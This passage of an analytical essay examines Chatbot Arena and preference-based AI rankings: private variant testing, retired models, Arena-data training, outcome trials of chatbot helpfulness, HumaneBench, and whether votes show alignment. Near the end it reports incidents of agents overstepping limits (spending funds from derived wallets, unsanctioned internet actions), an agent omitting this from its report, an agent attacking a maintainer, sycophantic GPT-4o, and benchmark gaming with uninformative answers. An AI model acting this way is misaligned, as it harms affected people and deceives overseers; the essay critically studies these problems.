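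How much Arena data a developer gets also depends on who hosts its model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers receives every prompt sent to it. If another company hosts the model, the developer often has to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data from that model's battles.

Past questions are useful to developers partly because visitors repeat them. In 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025, about a fifth of the prompts were exact or close duplicates. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Arena therefore gets fewer new questions than its design suggests, although most still differ from one month to the next.

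### What the training experiment found

Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain by training on Arena data. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps. The first copy used no Arena data, the second took 30% of its training examples from Arena battles, and the third took 70%. The remaining examples covered following instructions, mathematics, coding and tasks in several languages.

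The researchers then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts.

| Training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% relative gain reported in the paper's abstract. If human voters had produced these results, the third copy would have scored about 205 Arena points higher than the first. But the experiment did not measure Arena scores, and LMArena objected to its use of a fixed set of prompts and an LLM judge instead of human voters.

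The researchers relied on Arena-Hard's 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, but that figure comes from models that were not trained specifically for this test. Training on similar prompts might improve a model's ratings from GPT-4o more than its ratings from people. The correlation could therefore be weakest for the kind of model the researchers were studying.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" concludes that the gains from training on Arena data were specific to Arena, because scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, slightly declined. The decline is weak evidence, since a model can become much better at conversation while its MMLU score barely changes, as happened in the MT-Bench study. A better test would have had human judges assess answers to open-ended questions from people who had never visited Arena.

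Singh and colleagues call their estimate conservative because large developers may have five to ten times as much Arena data and could use it more skilfully. However, a leading developer starts with a much stronger model, which has probably already learned much of what it could learn from this data. The experiment shows that Arena data can greatly improve a small model's performance on Arena-like prompts, but it does not measure how many points the same data would add to a leading chatbot's Arena score.

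### Why removing models affects the ranking

Arena has to retire some models because developers withdraw them and new ones need battles. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had, without notice, almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena's official list of retired models contained only 47. They found that 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models were inactive.

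A retired model keeps its score, but that score becomes harder to compare with newer models' scores as visitors' questions change. In one of the researchers' simulations, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one task but only 20% of the time on another. If the two tasks were equally common, B would win 55% of battles and lead by about 35 points. If D were retired before visitors started asking about the second task, only the first task would count, and B would lead by about 382 points.

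The full simulation had four models and 2,000 battles, and the second task became more common halfway through. Removing D at that point changed the order of all four models. Arena's questions have changed too. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and the share in Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model that Arena retired in 2023 would have answered few questions in Russian, so excellent Russian would have done little to raise its score.

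Removing models can also leave the remaining ones in groups with no opponents in common. Votes within each group can rank its members but cannot show which group is stronger. In a second simulation, with seven models, four ended up in the wrong order because too few battles linked the models. The simulations show what could go wrong, but the researchers did not show that Arena's real network of battles had broken apart. LMArena's reply addressed the problem only by promising to mark retired models clearly.

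### How Arena changed its rules

In its April 2026 policy, Arena adopted some of the recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* but rejected the most important one, which would make developers publish every result (Arena, 2026).

| Recommendation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score permanently | Developers can withdraw unreleased models, and Arena sends them the results privately |
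| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers can test multiple variants if the site has capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena can retire models that are unavailable, outdated, or worse and more expensive than several rivals |
| Choose pairs of models that most reduce uncertainty | Most public models have equal chances, with adjustments such as more battles for new and leading models |
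| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena's main protection against variants that score well by luck is to mark a score as preliminary if the developer tested the model anonymously before releasing it. The label stays until the released model has received enough new votes. In its 2025 reply, Arena said it planned to use the label only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The 2026 policy drops the ten-model condition but does not specify how many votes are enough.

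This rule reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If private votes still count after 2,000 new ones arrive, the average error in the 27-variant example would be 7.5 points. The preliminary score is also available at launch, when it is most useful for advertising. By the time new votes lower it, fewer people may be paying attention.

The policy deals with the Maverick problem more directly. A developer that wants a listed score shortly before public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena will remove the model until it can test the public version. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test or prevent Arena from publishing the score.

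### What both sides stand to gain

Eight of the thirteen people who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked at Cohere or its research laboratory. Cohere submits open-weight models to Arena and would benefit if those models appeared in more battles. The study began, as the paper discloses, after the researchers noticed in November 2024 that their Aya Expanse model seemed to appear less often than proprietary models. Their interest is a reason to be careful with the headline figures, especially the simulated gain of 100 points, though it does not make the count of Meta's variants wrong.

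Arena also had a lot at stake. On 21 May 2025, soon after the dispute, it announced that it had raised $100 million. PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025) quotes Arena's promise to build a "neutral, open, community-driven platform". Admitting that a few companies could distort the ranking would have weakened that promise.

In September 2025, Arena began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. In a press release, LMArena (2026) names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with, and all three have models on its leaderboard. The paid service includes samples of the underlying user feedback, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Arena's annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) notes that customers pay for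 what they use, so this figure projects recent sales over a year and is not guaranteed income.

Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told reporters that the company competes "for the same dollar" as businesses that supply human feedback for training models. Arena therefore earns money by helping developers better satisfy the preferences that its public leaderboard measures. It also has a strong reason to protect the leaderboard's reputation, because developers would pay less for evaluations that nobody trusted.

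Singh and colleagues' research predates the paid service, so it provides no evidence on whether customers have an advantage. An outside auditor could check by comparing customers with other developers of similarly ranked models. The auditor would need to know how many variants each developer tested, how often Arena showed its models, and how far their scores fell once new votes arrived.

### Worthless answers and coordinated votes

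Benchmarks with LLM judges can fail more completely. In 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues reported in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a system could achieve high scores by giving the same uninformative answer to every question. A judge can therefore agree well with people on ordinary answers and still badly misjudge answers designed to exploit it.

This does not imply that leading developers cheat in this way, and anyone who read a few of the answers would notice. Correcting for length is not enough to prevent such cheating, because a worthless answer can be any length. Benchmark operators can protect against it by publishing the answers behind each score, having people check a sample, and testing whether a system's answers change with the question.

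*The Leaderboard Illusion* cites several studies showing that coordinated voters could also raise or lower a model's rank on voting sites, in some cases at low cost. A few dozen votes can be enough to change the order of closely matched models, as the study of deleted votes showed. A developer's employees, competitors or fans could all have a motive to manipulate the rankings.

Arena's defences against vote manipulation include checks for bots, limits on votes from each IP address, removal of duplicate prompts, and software that looks for malicious users. These measures make a large campaign harder but are less likely to detect many people who each cast a few plausible votes. Singh and colleagues warn that telling developers when a private test starts, and under what name, could make manipulation easier. They did not investigate whether anyone had manipulated the votes, partly because Arena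 removes suspicious votes before it releases data.

### Telling cheating from improvement

A developer can raise its score by cheating, overfitting, or making a chatbot that people actually prefer. Cheating includes organising votes or advertising another model's score as the product's own. Overfitting means adapting a chatbot so closely to Arena's questions and voters that the improvement does not carry over to other people. Selection luck is a separate problem because a developer can benefit from it without breaking any rules.

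New votes and new voters would help to distinguish these causes.

| Why the score rose | New Arena votes on the released model | Votes by other people on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| One variant was lucky | The gain disappears | The gain disappears |
| The developer released a weaker model than it tested | The gain disappears | The gain disappears |
| Coordinated voters favoured the model | The gain lasts while they keep voting | The gain disappears |
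| The model overfitted to Arena | The gain remains | The gain shrinks or disappears |
| The model improved at what users like | The gain remains | The gain remains |

To separate luck from the other causes, Arena would have to publish how many variants each developer tested, each variant's score, and a separate score based only on votes cast after release. Detecting coordinated votes would require the original voting records, including votes that Arena discarded. Arena could give an independent auditor access to these records without publishing users' identities.

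Arena could look for one kind of overfitting by marking every prompt that closely matches an earlier one. Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's battles use repeated prompts, and it wins 60% of those but only 50% of the rest. Its overall win rate is 52%, which puts it 14 points ahead of an otherwise equal rival. If Arena counted only new prompts, the lead would disappear. The comparison would need to match prompts by topic and difficulty, since repeated prompts may be easier for some models.

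This check would not detect a chatbot that had learned the tastes of Arena's regular visitors, such as a preference for long, cheerful answers. To detect that, researchers would need to recruit participants to ask their own questions, as in HUMAINE. If the chatbot did as well with them as on Arena, overfitting to Arena would be an unlikely explanation for its Arena score.

Arena defends private testing partly by arguing, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" is "a positive thing". That is reasonable if people prefer clearer explanations or fewer mistakes. But Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on Arena votes could win more approval with barely any gain in accuracy. A developer should therefore also have experts check the winning answers.

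None of this evidence is available for the experimental Maverick. Its high ranking shows that Arena's voters liked it, and outsiders can read some of the answers those voters chose in the published battles. But Meta released a different version, so independent researchers could not test whether other users liked the experimental one too.

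## Whether preferred answers help the people who receive them

People can like an answer that misinforms them or leads them into a bad decision. To find out whether preferred answers help, researchers need to test whether preference predicts what people know, decide or accomplish after reading them. Researchers have measured such outcomes in experiments, but mostly to compare using a chatbot with not using one, or to compare two versions of the same chatbot, rather than to compare the rival products that Arena ranks.

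### What a voter can know

A tenant who asks how to get her deposit back votes for one of two chatbot answers weeks before she learns whether her landlord will return it. Even if he does, that doesn't show the answer helped, because he might also have returned the deposit if she had followed the other answer. An experiment addresses this by randomly assigning people to different answers. The groups are then similar on average at the start, so the answers are the most likely cause of any clear difference in outcomes.

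Even the judgments people make on the spot depend on what they are asked to rate. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), people talked with several early models and rated TextDavinci best on most qualities, including fluency and interest. But they were about as inclined to continue talking to Davinci, which they rated higher only for how specific its replies were. The researchers suggest that people wanted replies that addressed what they had written. A single vote for the "better" answer doesn't show which of these judgments the voter made.

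### Good at exams, less use to patients

Language models get near-perfect scores on medical knowledge tests, and health authorities are considering chatbots as a first point of contact for patients, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a preregistered randomised trial by University of Oxford researchers, tested whether the public would benefit. The models did far better on their own than people did with the models' help.

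The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely to find out why. According to a press notice from Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes replied with misleading or incorrect information. The researchers concluded that current models are not ready for direct patient care, and that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated interactions had predicted the problems that arose with human users.

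The failure of the simulations matters because they are the obvious cheaper substitute for a trial. In a simulation, one language model plays the patient and another gives the advice. But a simulated patient that has the full case description can report every relevant symptom clearly, while someone with a bad headache may not realise that a stiff neck is worth mentioning.

A hypothetical example shows how this could reverse a ranking. Suppose chatbot A gives the right advice in 95% of cases when it has all the facts, and chatbot B does so in 85%. Users supply all the facts half the time and follow correct advice 80% of the time. If we ignore people who reach the right decision some other way, A leads to a good decision in 38% of cases and B in 34%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to four. If B asks more questions and obtains all the facts in 70% of cases, it leads to a good decision in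 about 48%, which makes it more helpful than A.

*ChatBench* found a similar gap outside medicine. It turned 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, into conversations in which a person had to find the answer with a chatbot's help. It also recorded how well people and the two models each did alone, and collected 144,000 answers and 7,336 conversations in all. A model's accuracy when working alone did not predict the accuracy of people using it.

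Both studies measured helpfulness by whether people got a task done. The Oxford trial provides evidence about whether consulting a chatbot helps, but it does not show which chatbot is best. It also gives reason for caution about HealthBench, which grades answers to prepared conversations and so cannot show what a real patient would have left out or done next.

Neither study tested votes, so neither shows that they are a poor guide. Arena has an advantage over exams because its visitors write their own prompts, with the omissions that real prompts contain. But a visitor who leaves out an important symptom is unlikely to notice that neither answer included a question about it.

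### Agreeable advice about a quarrel

Earlier evidence suggests that human votes may reward sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on sycophancy with 2,405 people in the United States. Their study is the clearest evidence that people can prefer answers that benefit them less.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had judged that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum. One experiment (804 people) also varied how warm and human-like the reply sounded, and the other (801 people) varied whether the researchers said it came from a person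 or an AI system.

In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The first endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots did.

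The table shows the estimated effect of the agreeable replies compared with the disapproving ones, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of consulting the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
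| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

The difference in rated quality would matter on a leaderboard, even though it looks small. In the live experiment, a user of the agreeable chatbot would give a higher rating than a user of the other one about 59% of the time, by a rough calculation from the confidence interval. A chatbot that won 59% of its battles would be more than 60 Arena points ahead. Arena's voters see both answers, though, and a disapproving reply might make them suspicious of the flattering one beside it.

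Scepticism did not seem to protect participants. They trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they believed an AI system had written it, but it influenced their judgment just as much. Many described the agreeable chatbot as objective or fair. A warmer tone made no clear difference to their views of the dispute, so style control would not remove this problem.

The study had no neutral group, an important weakness that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, so they compared approval with disapproval. The results cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think an apology was due. In the live chats, nobody had judged who was at fault, and the disapproving chatbot would have criticised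 even a participant who had done nothing wrong.

The experiments also didn't track whether participants acted on their intentions. An outcome study would ask participants a month later whether they had apologised, and ask the other person whether the apology had helped. The quality ratings measure how much users liked the advice at first, while willingness to repair the relationship is an early sign of whether the advice served their longer-term interests, assuming the relationship was worth repairing.

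Unlike the Oxford trial, this study is relevant to comparisons between chatbots, because it tested two versions built on the same model and people gave higher ratings to the one that appeared to have the worse effect. It does not show that chatbots ranked highly on Arena generally give worse advice, because a chatbot can rank highly for many reasons and personal quarrels are a small part of what Arena's visitors ask about.

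### Feeling faster and being faster

People can also misjudge how much a tool helps them after weeks of using it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their own large software projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour.

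The developers listed real tasks from those projects, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or disallowed AI tools for each task. Most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could choose not to use AI even when it was allowed, so the trial measured the effect of having access to it.

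Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their completion time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had done so by 20%. Over the 246 tasks, AI actually increased completion time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Economists and machine-learning experts had forecast average reductions of nearly 40%.

This gap between perceived and actual speed is more informative than the slowdown itself, which applies to people who knew their projects very well and to tools that are now old. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that later models might speed up the same developers. But the developers had used the tools for many hours and still mistook a slowdown for a speedup. An Arena voter, who judges two answers after a minute or two, has much less evidence.

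A follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18% (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and the new developers' time by 4% (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both results are consistent with no effect. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the original group's estimate as essentially unchanged, but METR's estimate for the returning developers changed from an increase in time in the first trial to a reduction in the follow-up.

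METR calls the new data "only very weak evidence" of how much faster developers have become, because people increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The missing tasks were probably those where AI would have saved the most time, so METR thinks the true gain is likely to be larger than its estimate. METR also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have put off some participants, and developers found it hard to report their time when they did other work while an AI agent was running.

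The first trial therefore cannot support the claim that AI slows programmers down today, but it still shows that feeling helped is poor evidence of having saved time. Speed is also only one benefit. A developer might reasonably prefer a tool that takes longer but makes the work less tiring, even if they wrongly believe it is faster.

METR (2026) later tried to ask about benefit more carefully. In early 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers about how much faster AI made them and, separately, how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was three times for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because someone may use AI to build an elaborate chart in an hour instead of a day, even though the project barely needed the chart. Even the figures for value may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain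 on two or more questions, and in the two cases where METR could inspect public results, it was confident that the respondents had overstated their gains.

An answer that helps the user can also burden other people, such as colleagues who have to review the extra code it produces, and they have no vote on it. *Vibe Coding* describes data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that tracks software teams. By May 2026 the gains for individuals had persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per batch of changes had all grown several times faster. The data are observational, so other changes at the companies could explain part of the increase.

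METR's trials compared how long tasks took with and without AI tools. They did not test whether a higher-ranked chatbot would have saved more time than a lower-ranked one.

### The missing test of the rankings

No published study appears to compare Arena's ranking, or an LLM judge's, directly with what happens to users. The nearest evidence is partial. *ChatBench* measures outcomes, but it covers two models and does not rank them by preference. Prolific, which runs HUMAINE, has a separate health project that compares the public's judgments of chatbots with clinicians' checks of the same models' advice. The project can show whether people prefer correct answers, but not whether those answers improved anyone's health.

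Cost is one reason for the gap. Suppose 50% of tenants who consult one chatbot recover their deposits, compared with 53% of those who consult another. A trial would need about 4,350 tenants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and researchers would have to follow all 8,700 until their disputes ended. Arena needs about 2,200 votes to have the same chance of detecting a 53% win rate, and its visitors provide them for free. Both developers might also have replaced their chatbots before the trial's results came in.

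A larger difference would be much easier to detect. If the recovery rates were 50% and 60%, 385 tenants in each group would be enough. Researchers could therefore start by comparing chatbots that are far apart on Arena. If a chatbot with a 200-point lead did not produce better outcomes, there would be little reason to advertise a ten-point lead as a benefit to users.

Researchers could also test the votes instead of the chatbots. They could take several hundred past battles about tenancy law and show each new participant either the winning or the losing answer, chosen at random. Participants would then explain their rights and decide what to do, and housing lawyers would mark their decisions without knowing which answer each participant had read. This would take days rather than months. It would show whether the answers voters prefer leave other people better prepared, but not whether those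 people recover their deposits.

### HumaneBench and the wellbeing of users

HumaneBench tries to score chatbots on care for users' wellbeing without waiting to see how those users fare. Building Humane Tech, which made the benchmark, argues that existing tests measure intelligence, accuracy and instruction-following but rarely examine whether a chatbot protects people's autonomy and psychological safety. *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* (Bellan, 2025) presents HumaneBench as a way to tell whether a chatbot safeguards users or merely keeps them engaged.

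The benchmark has 800 scenarios. In ForkLog's examples, a teenager asks whether to skip meals to lose weight, someone short of money asks about a payday loan, and a student plans to stay up all night before an exam. The makers tested each chatbot with its default settings, with instructions to put humane principles first, and with instructions to ignore them. They scored the answers against eight principles. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) reports that most chatbots behaved safely by default but were easy to steer into manipulative or harmful answers.

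That result concerns two different risks. The first condition is the most relevant to someone asking an ordinary chatbot for advice. The third shows what could happen if a company built a product on the same model and instructed it to keep users talking. A chatbot could do well in the first and badly in the third, and averaging the two would hide that difference.

Three LLMs judged the answers, and the makers also scored some by hand. All three LLMs could make the same mistake, such as rewarding an answer for sounding caring, so the makers would need to show how often the LLMs agreed with people on each principle. They would also need to say who those people were, because a teenager, a parent and a doctor might disagree about the best reply to the question about skipping meals.

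Building Humane Tech's *Can AI Be Humane?*, a page announcing a discussion of the results, describes the benchmark's aim as measuring both "how AI feels to humans" and human wellbeing. The experiments on quarrels suggest that these need separate measures, since the replies that people rated more highly had the worse apparent effect. HumaneBench measures neither directly, because its judges read text and predict what would be good for an imagined person.

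Such predictions are difficult because the right answer depends on facts about the user. *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, an essay from the Humane Tech newsletter, points out that reassurance can comfort someone who is grieving but harm someone whose anxiety has given them a false picture of their relationships, even though the two might send nearly identical messages. The essay also calls tests with one question and one answer inadequate, because people return to chatbots many times and can come to depend on them through replies that each look harmless.

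MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes an attempt to address the second problem by having a simulated user hold a longer conversation with the chatbot while pursuing a hidden goal. The simulated user comes in versions for teenagers and adults, and its messages include typing errors. This can reveal behaviour that a single answer would not. But the simulated patients failed to predict the Oxford trial's results, which is a reason for caution, and adding typing errors does not make a simulated user forget a symptom or worry about the answer afterwards.

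Scores like HumaneBench's are useful for finding answers that almost nobody would defend, such as encouraging a teenager to skip meals. HumaneBench measures whether answers conform to its makers' principles. Its scores do not yet show that people who use a high-scoring chatbot sleep better, borrow less or have stronger friendships. A trial could test this by assigning people to chatbots with high and low scores and following them for several months.

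### Should users decide what helps them?

One argument for using preferences is that users know what they are trying to achieve. A tenant who is moving abroad may not need a reference from her landlord, so a threatening letter could suit her better than a lawyer grading the answers would expect. Someone who asks for a joke or a story has already received most of the benefit by the time they vote. For such requests, whether the user liked the answer is close to a direct measure of whether it helped, and a panel of experts would add little.

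Someone also has to choose which outcomes to measure. METR measured time, and some developers told it that the quality of their work changed too. Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to repair a relationship, which is usually admirable but would be bad for someone whose partner mistreats them. They note in their preprint that their human comparison answers probably reflect American norms and that ideal behaviour will vary between people and cultures. Experts who decide in advance what is good for users can make mistakes about a particular user that the user would have noticed.

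In HumaneBench's payday loan scenario, a judge might reward a chatbot for discouraging the loan, which would often be good advice. But a borrower who needs to repair her car by Monday to keep her job might be better off with a clear explanation of the interest and the repayment date. If developers trained a chatbot to score well with that judge, it would lecture her about the loan instead, and its score would improve even though its answer might help her less.

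These arguments justify asking users, but not asking them only once, right after they read the answer. Users can know what they want without knowing whether an answer will help them get it. The tenant is the best judge of whether she wants her deposit back or a quiet departure, but she has no special knowledge of tenancy law. The developers in METR's first trial knew exactly what they wanted from their tools and were still wrong about how much time they had saved.

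A benchmark could let users judge answers with more information by asking them again later. Arena could invite visitors who had asked for practical advice to return after a month and say which answer they now wished they had followed. Many would not reply, and those who did would know the result of only one course of action, so researchers would need to interpret the second vote cautiously. But it would be hard to call this approach paternalistic, since users would still make the judgment. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may also shift once someone points out the sycophancy. A benchmark could test this by explaining it to half the voters before they choose.

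Another way to learn how much people value a chatbot is to find out what they would give up to keep it. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it estimated the salaries itself and the answers varied enormously. It proposes a stricter version in which some respondents actually lose access. That would measure a considered preference formed over months of use, though the preference could still reflect a mistaken belief about the benefits.

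Preferences are least reliable when other people bear the consequences of an answer. The other person in a quarrel does not vote on the advice, and neither do the colleagues who must check a programmer's code. Asking the user later would not solve this, because the user may be satisfied. Votes are a sensible guide to which chatbot helps more with recipes, travel plans and stories, because users can soon judge the result and are the ones most affected by a mistake. A developer that claims its chatbot helps with medical decisions, legal threats or personal conflicts should have to show what happened to the people who took the advice.

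## What a high score shows about alignment

A high preference ranking shows that users like a chatbot's answers, but an aligned chatbot also has to behave well when users cannot see what it is doing and when pleasing them would harm someone else. Some people treat these rankings as evidence of alignment as well as helpfulness, reasoning that if users prefer one chatbot to another, it must be better aligned with human values. Arena used similar language when it released its ranking software in December 2025, linking open science to AI's "alignment with the needs and preferences of all users".

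### What the inference needs

The step from "people prefer this chatbot" to "this chatbot is better aligned" depends on five assumptions:

1. Voters can see everything about the chatbot's behaviour that matters.
2. They would still endorse their choice after thinking about it and learning what followed.
3. Their votes take account of other people whom the chatbot affects.
4. The chatbot behaves the same way elsewhere, including in long tasks that nobody watches.
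5. It wins because of how it is disposed to treat people, and not because it knows more or writes better.

A chatbot that ignores instructions or refuses reasonable requests will lose head-to-head comparisons, so a capable chatbot with a very low preference score may be failing to do what its users intend. A high score is weaker evidence of alignment, because a chatbot can please its users and still be dishonest or harmful. Askell and colleagues define an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, and a vote doesn't measure the three separately.

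Human values have to come from humans, which is a good reason to ask the public. But Arena's voters judge answers, and a voter may not know how the chatbot produced the one she likes. If she would object strongly to the method, her vote won't reflect that.

### What the voter never learns

A model's final answer can leave out what it did to complete a task, as an incident at OpenAI shows. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, an internal research model had to deploy contracts on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain but could not get the test currency it needed. It wrote a script that derived accounts from publicly known recovery phrases, found 362 addresses, and spent funds from one of them. The currency had no monetary value, and the model reasoned that the account was effectively abandoned. Its final report did not mention where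 the funds came from. This happened on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI discovered it on 25 September.

A second agent might have stopped and explained that it could not get the currency. A voter comparing the two reports would probably have chosen the first agent's, because only that agent appeared to have finished the job. OpenAI took three months to notice what its model had done, even though it had the full record.

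Votes also leave out the people an agent harms. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider. A user who wanted the change accepted might have approved of the agent's persistence, but the maintainer could not have voted on the agent's behavior.

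Long tasks with tools give a model more chances to do things nobody asked for. In a cybersecurity challenge run by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions on the open internet, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. An agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple. Voters on Arena's text board compare written answers, so their votes don't measure how a model behaves in a task like this.

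### Capability that looks like alignment

Even if voters could see everything, a chatbot might win because it is more capable. In 2024, Ren and colleagues tested how much this problem affects safety benchmarks in general. They combined each model's results on standard capability tests into one number, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's scores correlated with that number across models. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

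In one study, scores on both MT-Bench and Arena rose with general capability. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) summarises the study's wider result. Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scores on MACHIAVELLI, which tests for unethical behaviour and power-seeking in text games, correlated negatively with capability.

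This is a problem of discriminant validity, because a measure of alignment should be distinguishable from a measure of ability. If an alignment score correlates at 0.8 with capability, capability accounts for 64% of the variation in the score. The remaining 36% could reflect alignment, writing style, or noise. Suppose a model scores 1,480 on Arena, while equally capable chatbots usually score 1,450. The extra 30 points might come from greater honesty, or from longer answers and a warmer tone.

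A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark measures only capability. A chatbot needs knowledge to avoid repeating falsehoods, and developers with the most capable models may also do the most work on alignment. A benchmark with a low correlation may still fail to measure alignment, since random scores wouldn't correlate with capability either. Ren and colleagues' test is most useful for rejecting weak claims. If a new model scores higher on a benchmark that usually rises with capability, its developer needs other evidence that the model is safer and not just more capable.

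Newer work suggests that some parts of alignment can be separated from capability. Petrova and Burden cite the honesty benchmark MASK, which found no correlation between honesty and general capability. That makes preference scores harder to defend as a measure of alignment, because a ranking that rises with capability would be a poor guide to honesty.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which users' approval was a misleading sign of how well a model behaved. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published a short explanation the next day and a longer one on 2 May.

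OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals, which score answers in different ways. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how memory was used, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

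Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked experts to try the model, and ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their response with that of other users. The model did well on the automated tests, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy. It went ahead because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

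Users' ratings helped to train the model and then helped to justify releasing it. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their ratings can teach the model to flatter, and their later ratings cannot reveal the fault. The same applies to a developer that trains on Arena votes and then cites its Arena score.

Many users did notice the problem, however, and complained publicly within days, after seeing how the model behaved across many conversations. In its first account, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Asking users about the chatbot's general behaviour might have revealed the problem when ratings of individual answers did not.

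The case is limited evidence. OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, it published no figures from the A/B tests, and a thumbs-up for one answer differs from a vote between two. The update also changed several things at once, so the new ratings were probably only part of the cause.

OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to experts' impressions, and let some users try new versions early and comment on them. Under these rules, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update.

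### Agent Arena's signals

Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models by what happens while they use tools to do jobs such as writing software or preparing a document. In one week the platform recorded 160,480 tasks, and the average session contained about 16.5 tool calls.

The first version used five signals. One of them involves Bash, a program that lets an agent control a computer by typing commands.

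| Signal | What counts in the agent's favour | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on the task is "approve" | The agent only claimed to have finished |
| Praise vs. complaint | The user's messages contain more praise than complaint | The work looks good but is wrong |
| Steerability | The user accepts a fix after correcting the agent | The user never noticed a mistake to correct |
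| Bash recovery | The agent needs few further commands to recover from its own error | The command works but does damage |
| Tool hallucination | The agent never tries to use a tool that doesn't exist | The agent misuses a real tool |

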